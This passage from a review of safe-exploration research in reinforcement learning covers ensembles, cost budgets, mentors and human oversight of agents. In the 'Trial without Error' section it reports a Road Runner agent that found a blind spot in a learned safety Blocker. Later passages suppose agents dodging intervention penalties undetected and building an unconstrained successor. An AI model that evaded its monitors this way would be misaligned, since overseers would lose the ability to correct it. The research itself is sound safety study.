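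ρ(o | a) = T(o | a) · exp(β·V(o)) / Z

where T is the true probability, V is the agent's current estimate of the outcome's value, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a negative β, disappointing outcomes happen more often than they should, as if an opponent had anticipated the agent's choice. The researchers prove that, for small β, an agent trained on this experience learns approximately the mean-plus-variance values given above.

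For example, take the box with five red and five green marbles and set β = −1. The formula makes red come up 88% of the time, so the agent learns a value of about −0.76 for a box that is really worth 0. It also learns a value of about −0.3 for a box with eight green marbles and two red ones, so it would turn that box down for a certain 0, even though the true average is 0.6. (These figures are arithmetic from the formula, not results from the paper.)

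The trained networks behaved roughly this way. The five agents trained for each setting were tested on all 66 possible mixes of red, white and green marbles, always against an urn of white ones. With β = −1, the agents chose the white urn most of the time. As β rose, they chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its payoffs varied widely. Agents trained with β = 0 were nearly neutral.

In a second experiment, the agents could not see into the urns and had to learn about them over 20 draws. Agents with β at or below zero always started with the urn whose marbles were all the same colour. This was a sensible way to explore, because one draw revealed everything about that urn. Agents with β = −1 then mostly kept drawing from it.

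This method can make agents too cautious. A single number, β, sets the agent's attitude to every gamble, and there is no general rule for choosing it. A simpler version, which drew just two outcomes and always kept the more extreme one, made the agents' behaviour too extreme to be useful. The method also only changes how often existing outcomes occur. If the simulator never produces a particular accident, the rigged simulator won't either, so the training does nothing about dangers that nobody thought of.

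### Training an agent to respond to novelty

To handle ambiguity, the agent needs a way to detect that a situation is new. The DeepMind researchers used an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same tasks from different random starting weights. The networks all learn roughly the same values for familiar tasks. Training doesn't constrain their outputs for unfamiliar inputs, so their predictions there tend to differ, and the spread between them can be used to measure novelty.

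The researchers trained an ensemble of 20 networks on urns of red, white and green marbles and then froze them. They then trained another network, the top policy, to make the choices. It received only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's value estimates for each action, along with its own last action and reward. Its training urns also contained blue marbles, which the ensemble had never seen. The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to the ensemble and the top policy.

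The spread in the ensemble's estimates grew with the number of yellow marbles, as intended. When blue marbles had earned a reward of −1 in training, the agent chose the safe urn more often as the number of yellow marbles rose, but when they had earned a positive reward, it increasingly chose the urn with the yellow marbles.

The same thing happened when agents collected marbles in a small grid. Agents picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey marbles after bad experience with blue ones, and more after good experience. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer of the rewarding green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

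This experiment supports the first view as much as the second. The designer still determines the agent's attitude by choosing the training tasks, and if unfamiliar objects all turned out well in training, the agent becomes bolder than a Bayes-optimal one. The experiment adds a signal that lets the agent apply its experience with one unfamiliar object to another. Without that signal, an ordinary meta-trained agent could learn that blue marbles are bad but would have no reason to extend this to yellow ones.

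For the same reason, the researchers restrict what the top policy can see. If it received the marbles' colours directly, it could learn to avoid blue and ignore the ensemble, and would then be useless when something new appeared. The drawback is that an agent that can't see what an unfamiliar thing is has to treat all unfamiliar things in much the same way. The researchers leave for future work how to let the response depend on context without losing the ensemble's signal.

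### Planning for the worst of several reward models

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also use an ensemble, but they don't train the agent on examples of novelty. Their agent learns what earns reward in a familiar setting, then has to choose a policy for a new one without any reward feedback.

In their main task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers call asking for help, always gives 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent is shown pictures of clothing. A person who had noticed that asking for help always earns a reward would probably choose it for a picture of a boot. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The network still predicts a reward for each of the ten digits when the input is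 a boot, and the agent doesn't ask for help if any of those predictions is above 0.25.

To avoid this, the researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict reward from the same digits, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. They then searched for a policy with an algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. In each round, it draws N of the networks, evaluates the current policy under each, and adjusts the policy to do better under the k networks that gave it the lowest scores. Over many rounds, this approximately maximises

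E[ (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k) / k ]

where v₁ is the policy's lowest return among the N networks, v₂ the second lowest, and so on. If k equals N, this is an ordinary average. The most cautious version they tested was 1-of-20.

The researchers never tell the algorithm that the help action is safe. The help action earned the same reward for every training image, so all the networks learn to predict about 0.25 for it, whatever the picture. When the picture is a boot, their predictions for the other actions differ. If the policy answers "seven", at least one network in 20 is likely to predict a low reward for that answer, which makes the help action look better.

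The results depended heavily on how the search was set up. The 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 29% of the 10,000 clothing images when a single search covered them all, and on 89% when each image had its own search. A single search selects the network that is worst for the policy on average across the whole set, which may still be favourable for a particular boot, whereas a separate search selects the worst network for that boot. The higher figure therefore requires a new search for every unfamiliar image.

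On pictures of letters, the separate searches led the policy to ask for help 68% of the time. The letters it did not ask about were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o, s and z. On ordinary digits, the 1-of-20 policy stayed accurate and asked for help at most 2% of the time.

Caution hurt performance more in a harder version of the task. A correct answer earned between 1 and 10 points depending on the digit, a wrong answer lost points, and asking for help earned only 0.05, and only when a signal showed that help was available. On clothing, the cautious policies often asked for help when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked, and chose answers with smaller possible losses. But with separate searches and help available, the 1-of-20 policy got only 84% of familiar digits right, compared with 99% for the policy that averaged over all ten of its sampled networks. The 1-of-20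 policy asked for help on about 10% of the digits, earning 0.05 points each time where a correct answer would have earned at least 1.

A driving task tested the method on longer sequences of decisions. The agent drove a car along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side, gaining 1 point for each space it moved forward and losing 2 for each ditch space it drove on. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice the car's speed. The car's top speed was slightly too fast to be safe, given how far ahead the agent could see. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the new setting they also appeared on the road.

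Policies that averaged over the networks drove at full speed nearly all the time, since driving fast on the road had earned high rewards in training. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the cautious policies took those networks into account.

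### When the networks agree and are wrong

Both methods work only if the networks disagree in dangerous situations. In the driving task, the agent had already lost points by hitting obstacles in the ditch. If it had never hit anything in training, the networks would have had no evidence that collisions are bad, and any of them would have had less reason to predict it. Reading the letter o as a zero is harmless, but an ensemble could likewise agree that a dangerous object is safe because it resembles a familiar one. Networks with the same design and training data may well share such mistakes.

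Mohammedalamen and colleagues found one failure of this kind. They repeated the digit task with a little noise in the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the images. Planning for worse cases then no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks had seen too little data to learn that the help action was reliable, so it no longer stood out as the safe choice. With 10% of the images, the effect returned and was stronger than with all of them. This is a problem for safe exploration, because an agent has the least data when it starts, which is also when it most needs to be careful.

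The algorithm also requires complete knowledge of how actions change the state, and treats only the rewards as uncertain. A car on snow faces both kinds of uncertainty, about how its brakes will respond and about how bad a skid would be. The algorithm also stores a separate entry for every state, so in this form it can't handle large problems. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, meant to add to human judgement and safety planning instead of replacing them.

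The experiments also don't show how an agent would stop being cautious once it learned that something was safe. An agent that only plans for the worst will avoid unfamiliar things and may never find out which of them are harmless. Research on constraints deals with this problem more directly.

### Exploring within a cost budget

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a constrained Markov decision process with a cost budget d. The agent knows the reward and cost functions but not the dynamics (how its actions change the state). It has to learn the dynamics while staying within the budget in every episode. The agent explores during training, while it is still updating its model and policy.

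From its data so far, the ActSafe agent builds a model that predicts the next state and gives an error margin σ for each prediction. Many possible dynamics are consistent with these margins. ActSafe is pessimistic about costs, so it allows a policy only if its expected cost is within budget under the worst of the possible dynamics. It is optimistic about information, and among the allowed policies it looks for the one that could take the agent where the model is least certain:

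maximise over π and f: E[ Σ σ(s_t, a_t) ], subject to: max over f′ of E[C] ≤ d

Here f and f′ both range over the dynamics consistent with the data. The agent uses f to plan where it might learn most and f′ to check the cost.

For example, suppose an agent driving a car starts out knowing that 20 km/h is safe. At that speed it can learn how the brakes respond, which may be enough to show that 30 km/h is also safe. The best policy may be well outside the set of policies the agent can trust at first, so ActSafe uses a fixed number of episodes to enlarge that set before it pursues reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

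As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget, and that after enough episodes the agent comes close to the best policy it could safely reach. The proof requires smooth dynamics, random noise of a known form, error margins that contain the true dynamics, and at least one policy that is safe from the start. As and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect safety without prior knowledge of this kind. The number of episodes needed may also be very large, since in the theorem it grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length.

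A version of ActSafe close to the theory was tested on two standard control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe never broke the safety limits, while a version without the pessimism and an existing exploration method both did. ActSafe's caution also left it with a lower reward than either of them.

For simulated robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the error margins with the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks. They multiplied this disagreement by a hand-chosen weight and added it to the cost. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to this version, because nothing ensures that the networks' disagreement covers their real errors. The agent also began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. After that, it broke the constraints much less often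 than earlier methods, although one of those earned slightly more reward. The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out the initial data collection, when the agent had the least training. As and colleagues suggest that in practice the initial data could come from a controlled or supervised setting.

### Falling back on a safe policy

A later algorithm from the same research group makes fuller use of the safe starting policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE EXPLORATION VIA POLICY PRIORS*, object that ActSafe first trains a policy unrelated to the task and may perform very badly during this training. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores and pursues reward at the same time, and switches to a cautious prior policy whenever it might otherwise exceed its budget. The prior policy can come from a simulator or from existing data. This fallback resembles the mentor in the third view.

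SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost in each episode. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took that action and the prior policy then took over. The agent may go ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s_t, a_t) < d

where Q is the pessimistic estimate as of step t. The factor γᵗ discounts it to the start of the episode, and the running total discounts past costs in the same way. Otherwise, the prior policy takes control. The agent can therefore do things that the prior policy would never do, as long as the prior policy could still bring the episode to an end within budget.

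The agent plans in a simulation built from its learned model. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to keep control wherever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to explore. As the model improves, the pessimistic cost estimates fall, and the prior policy has to take over less often.

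Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. They also show that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes conditions similar to ActSafe's, and also that the prior policy's expected future cost from any state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. In effect, the prior policy must be able to recover from any dangerous situation the exploring agent gets into. A cautious policy trained in a simulator may not meet this condition in states it never visited there.

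In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy under slightly wrong dynamics and then let SOOPER continue under the correct ones. SOOPER kept within the limit in all five and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, it satisfied the constraint throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy. This is stronger evidence than a simulation gives, though the task was small and someone returned the car to the start after each episode. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems, which are learning without such resets and providing guarantees for particular states instead of for the expected cost of an episode.

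The objection that motivated the second view also applies to constraints, because designers who can't list every danger in the training tasks can't list them all in a cost function either. ActSafe and SOOPER protect against unexpected ways of causing a harm that the designer has defined. The reward ensemble of Mohammedalamen and colleagues can sometimes flag a harm that nobody defined, but only when the agent knows exactly what its actions will do. The race car learned to avoid the tyres because its designers had attached a cost to hitting them. If someone had left a camera on the track, the car would have had no incentive to steer around it unless hitting it slowed the car down.

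## The view that a person must be able to step in

Supporters of the third view believe that some knowledge of danger must come from outside the agent, and that a mentor can supply it while the agent is acting. For example, a person beside the race track could have stopped the car before it reached the camera, even if nobody had thought about cameras beforehand.

### Why an agent can't safely learn everything alone

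The main argument is a proof about asymptotically optimal agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is in. This is a weak requirement, since even an agent in a trap meets it if it does as well as the trap allows.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every course of action forever. Suppose an agent instead pulls a lever ten times and then gives it up for good. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with an environment in which an eleventh pull would bring the highest possible reward forever. If the agent is in that environment, it will do badly by never pulling the lever again, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

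Some of those actions could destroy the agent. If each attempt destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, this limit is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only by losing the opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable agent would mean losing much of its ability to act. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

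One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be certain he wasn't missing out.

The proof doesn't apply to an agent that stops trying to learn everything, as a Bayes-optimal agent may. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start, but an agent that tries it at step 100 and gets 0 does best never to try it again. The paper calls this behaviour reasonable.

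The result therefore doesn't refute the first view. It shows that in a world with traps, an agent can stay safe only by leaving some things untried, and it can't learn from its own experience which things to avoid. An agent can learn this from a mentor or, if it was meta-trained, from training tasks that contained the relevant dangers.

### Leaving the exploring to someone else

The same paper describes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from a stretch of the mentor's behaviour, the more likely it is to defer. Because Mentee begins with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

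The researchers tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. It scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

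But only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it acts on its own judgement, it maximises expected reward, and a wrong prediction can still lead it into a disaster. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by making the agent pessimistic as well. At each step their agent does the following:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of its models of the world and of the mentor's policy.
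2. It collects its most probable world models, starting from the top, until together they hold more than a share β of the total probability.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return across those models is as high as possible.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn. If this beats the worst-case return from step 3 by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case return is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent does.

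Planning for the worst case resembles the reward ensemble described earlier, but here the agent is also uncertain about what its actions do. The fourth step keeps the agent from becoming too pessimistic to act, because it can see the mentor do things that the agent would never have risked.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, for instance the agent emptying a reservoir. One of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can favour the true model over this gloomy one, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed at some number c. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model is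 among those the agent plans for, and the worst-case return from causing E is zero. The agent then does something else, or defers if every option looks that bad. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. The necessary pessimism can be extreme, however. If c and w were both 1/100, keeping the probability below 1% would take a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period in which the mentor makes every decision would in effect raise w.

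The theorems assume that the agent's models include the real world and the mentor's policy, that real rewards never fall below some small positive number, and that a program can recognise E within fixed limits on time and memory. The calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent needs its mentor.

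### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar effect from a simpler change. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose, which explains the name. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward, without singling out the worst models.

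The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs behave like the real world up to a certain moment and then give a reward of −L forever, so they must specify that moment. "The first time anyone opens the reservoir gate" is a short description, so a program that uses it is fairly short and gets noticeable weight. An ordinary moment in a long history may have no better description than its step number, which takes more bits. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore measure a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest program that would read the history and halt at exactly that point, with a shorter program meaning greater novelty.

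The agent hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, the plan's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, even if everything else goes perfectly. The agent therefore hands over control by the time q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L = 999. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. This happens at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then keeps control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor.

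There are two main theorems. The first says that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. This improves on the 2020 paper, which had one mentor and no rate. The second says that the agent, when acting for itself, is never the first to cause an event E, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

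where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. The theorems assume that the real world is among the agent's models and that real rewards are never negative. To conclude that E never happens at all, one also has to trust the mentors not to cause it.

Each extra bit in the description of a disaster doubles the L that the designer needs. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove an upper limit on the expected number of safety handovers that grows in proportion to L. Protecting against disasters that take longer to describe may therefore mean many more handovers.

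The random handovers could be an even greater burden. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the theorem puts mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth. These shares are calculated from the schedule, and the paper does not report them. The share eventually goes to zero, but the mentors would almost have to be trusted programs instead of people.

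Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run their agent exactly, and they report no experiments. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If none of the mentors can achieve some excellent result, the agent may never achieve it either, because it would be unprecedented.

### How many questions an agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent has to consult a mentor. At each step in their model, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's medical record, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe, but it aims to keep the product of these probabilities high. Small risks therefore accumulate, so an agent that takes a 1 in 1,000 risk at each step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe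 over 1,000 steps and a less than 0.01% chance over 10,000.

They assume that what the mentor does for one input is almost as safe for a very similar one. But if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small regions, where the right action in one region reveals nothing about the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks will never ask about most regions, so it has to guess there, and the risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

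The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weight on each candidate policy and shifts weight towards those that agree with the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random times, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks and its risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own both approach zero.

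The limit on questions per step falls to zero slowly when inputs are complicated. If an input consists of n numbers, the limit on the total number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this is about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and 720,000 when n is 10. The algorithm might ask less often in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

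In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and whether it could also earn a high reward was an open problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can in Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The algorithm's regret and the number of questions it asks its mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps, and nobody has to reset the agent. This solves, in theory, one of the problems that the race-car researchers left open, learning without resets, for agents that have a mentor and can transfer what they learn between similar states.

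### A person who watches every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent as it learned three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game and could replace a dangerous action with a safe one. When this happened, the agent received a penalty for the action it had attempted. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. It replaced the overseer for the rest of the training, which ran at full speed.

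Atari games involve no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

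The researchers also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes after the human phase but no longer had anyone to block them. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was apparently forgetting. The agent's weights kept changing, and the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game. This is also a problem for the second view, since an agent that has learned to avoid a penalty may not keep avoiding it for the rest of its training.

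Road Runner was harder because the agent could earn more points by getting past the Blocker. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found errors in the human labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been.

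Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. The agent attempted catastrophes that often only because it was untrained. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted about one in every 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge is at least a year, because the agent has to reach many rooms before it has seen all the ledges it could fall from.

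These figures come from 2017 agents, and newer agents may need far fewer frames to learn a game. However, Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent that learns faster can increase the human labour, because it soon stops providing examples of what to block. They suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which is practical only if someone can block every attempt or run the training in a simulator.

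Roboticists have since developed many ways of using human corrections, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several of them. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger uses estimates of novelty and risk. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the correction doesn't have to be close to optimal. HIL-SERL trains on stored corrections from the supervisor. In most such systems, a person still has to watch the robot, choose when to step in and supply the right action. UniIntervene++ gives all three jobs to a second learned agent, which also decides when to hand control back. A person can still take over if needed. The second agent learns alongside the robot's policy, so it too has the least experience at the start.

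### What training teaches about asking

An agent can also learn from its training tasks whether to ask. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that asking a mentor costs c and changes the agent's decision with probability p. A changed decision is then worth g on each of the m decisions that remain. Asking pays when

p · g · m > c

With c = 2, p = 0.1 and g = 1, asking increases expected reward only if more than 20 decisions remain. An agent that trains on tasks of ten decisions loses 1 on average by asking at the start, so an outer loop that maximises reward will train it not to ask. If its owner then uses it for 1,000 decisions in a row, one early question would gain 98 on average, but the agent may still not ask. Like the networks that had learned never to pull the unknown arm, it would get no evidence that it should change.

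The designer can change this through the tasks. If the penalty for a bad decision is ten times as large, so that g = 10, asking is worthwhile when more than two decisions remain. Longer tasks have a similar effect, and so does a smaller penalty for asking, or even a reward for it, as in the digit task described earlier. The number m also depends on how widely an answer applies. If situations differ so much that the mentor's answer is useful only once, m is 1 however long the task lasts. This is close to the worst case in the 2024 proof, where an answer about one region does not help in the next.

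A designer can also make an agent ask too often. If training doesn't penalize questions, the agent has a reason to ask whenever the answer might help, but in use each question takes up somebody's time. In the Pong example, the agent attempts one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. A person who has to approve every action, at 0.8 seconds each, would check for about 22 hours on average before reaching one that matters. Most people would probably be approving actions without looking by then, so the agent could end up with no more real supervision than one that never asks.

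Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations. This saves labour, but safety then depends on the program that calls the person back. They note that this program must not miss a single new kind of catastrophe.

An agent may also learn to get around correction. The Road Runner agent learned to do this by trial and error, because actions that got past the Blocker earned more reward. No one has shown that it represented the Blocker as an opponent. A penalty for each intervention could have a similar side effect, since an agent can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by behaving badly in ways the supervisor doesn't notice.

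### When the mentor is wrong

These guarantees all compare the agent with its mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that does nearly as well may cause one too. Plaut and colleagues accept this in the 2024 paper and suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid that application.

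The designs differ in what the person must do, though. An overseer who blocks actions has to recognise danger in time. Saunders and colleagues therefore used only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, and they had to slow the games down. The overseers were two of the researchers, and some of their labels were still wrong. A mentor in the theoretical designs only has to act safely when in control. Cohen and Hutter consider this more realistic, because a person may not foresee that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions will end badly, but would never carry out such a sequence themselves.

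Golden Handcuffs also gives some protection against a mentor's occasional mistakes. If L is large enough, an event has to happen many times before the agent is free to repeat it. This helps with small errors, but not with a catastrophe, which does its harm the first time it happens.

A safe mentor may also be less safe after taking over from someone else. A pilot who would never put a helicopter into a steep dive may not know how to get out of one. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. They describe a more serious case in which the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may have no way to stop the successor.

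## Does training find the exploration that the tasks reward?

The three views rest partly on claims that experiments can check. The first view, for example, assumes that training finds the policy its tasks reward. If training often fails to find it, a designer could choose tasks that reward exploration and still get an agent that never explores.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) argue in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* that an agent can learn to explore by maximising reward alone if three conditions hold. Norman and Clune (2023), however, argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that training for total reward can teach an agent to avoid exploring, even when exploring would more than double its reward.

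### Exploration without a bonus

Many algorithms give the agent a bonus reward for trying unfamiliar things. Rentschler and Roberts asked when an agent would explore without one. They proposed that tasks must recur, so that early discoveries stay useful, and that the agent must be able to remember those discoveries. They also expected that training would have to credit early actions for rewards that come much later.

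To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model made by Meta. The model reads a record of recent actions, observations and rewards and estimates the value of each possible next action. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained it by Q-learning, which moves the estimate for an action towards

reward + γ · (highest estimated value at the next step)

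The tasks were three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a small grid maze with holes in it. In the maze, the agent earns a reward only by reaching the goal, and earns more for getting there quickly. After each episode, the program replaces the task with probability 1/n, so a lifetime lasts n episodes on average. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an agent that already knows the task.

On bandits, the agent scored 0.704 when lifetimes averaged 30 episodes, 0.325 when they averaged three and 0.043 when the task changed after every episode. In the maze, the score fell from 0.670 to −0.050 over the same range. The scores for the shortest lifetimes had to be low, because a discovery is useless if the task changes straight away.

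The agent's score also depended on its memory. In the maze, it scored 0.670 with a memory of 1,024 tokens (the units in which a language model reads its input), 0.120 with 256 and about 0 with 64. Bandit episodes use fewer tokens, so the agent still scored 0.547 with 64, but it did no better than chance with 32. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) likewise describes exploration and memory as complementary, since exploring more doesn't help an agent that can't retain what it saw.

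*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar principle, that exploring is worthwhile only if the agent can try again. Its objective scores a policy on the best of several tries. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the agent is 75% sure which is which. With one try, it should always choose the likelier arm. If the best of two tries counts, it should choose that arm only 75% of the time, because repeating a failed choice can't improve the result. Agents trained this way explored simplified Atari games without an exploration bonus. This supports the requirement that tasks recur, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward maximisation is enough, because the researchers changed the objective.

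### Exploring without credit for later rewards

Rentschler and Roberts set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that training gave an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. To their surprise, the maze score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 but the bandit score hardly changed.

Their explanation involves Thompson sampling, the bandit version of the posterior sampling described earlier. It draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its current belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. The researchers suggest that their network does something similar by accident, because its estimates shift with irregular details of the record in its memory. Before each test, they filled that memory with random play. When they repeated a test on the same bandit with different records, the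 agent's choices varied widely at first and became more uniform as it gathered evidence. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that it has no theoretical proof.

There may be a simpler explanation. None of the arms has a known payout, so an agent that always pulls the arm that looks best will still switch after a few low payouts. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a greedy rule on five-armed bandits. Over 300 pulls, it averaged a reward of 1.01 per pull, compared with 1.04 for UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms it has rarely tried. But in a quarter of the games, the greedy rule had abandoned the best arm for good by the 50th pull, while UCB had done so in about 3%. Rentschler and Roberts measure exploration mainly by total reward, which can hide this kind of failure.

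Exploration did emerge in the maze, but it was neither reliable nor safe. Over ten runs in one maze, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and about 0.2% from the eighth episode on. It apparently learned where the holes were by falling into them, which carried no penalty except losing the chance to reach the goal. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found one early by luck and stopped exploring.

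### How training can teach an agent not to explore

Norman and Clune describe a trap that can arise early in training. An agent with random weights can't yet make good use of what it discovers, so exploring lowers its reward, and training makes it explore less. Once it stops exploring, it no longer gets the experience it needs to learn to use its discoveries, so exploring would still lower its reward.

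The earlier choice between a known and an unknown option shows how demanding this can be. Over ten steps, trying the unknown option once was worth +1, provided that the agent responded correctly to the result. Suppose instead that on each of the nine later steps it picks the right option with probability q. The try is then worth

−5/4 + 9 · (7q/4 − 3/2)

When q is 1/2, this is about −6.9, and it is positive only when q exceeds 94%. An agent that always takes the known option gets 0. So until the agent is very reliable, training pushes it towards the known option, even though the best policy for these tasks is to try the other one.

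Norman and Clune tested this on bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0, so a typical unknown arm is worse than the known one, but the best of the nine is usually much better. RL² averaged a total reward of 56.1, and four of its five training runs produced agents that pulled only the known arm and earned exactly 50. Thompson sampling earned 123.3 on the same bandits.

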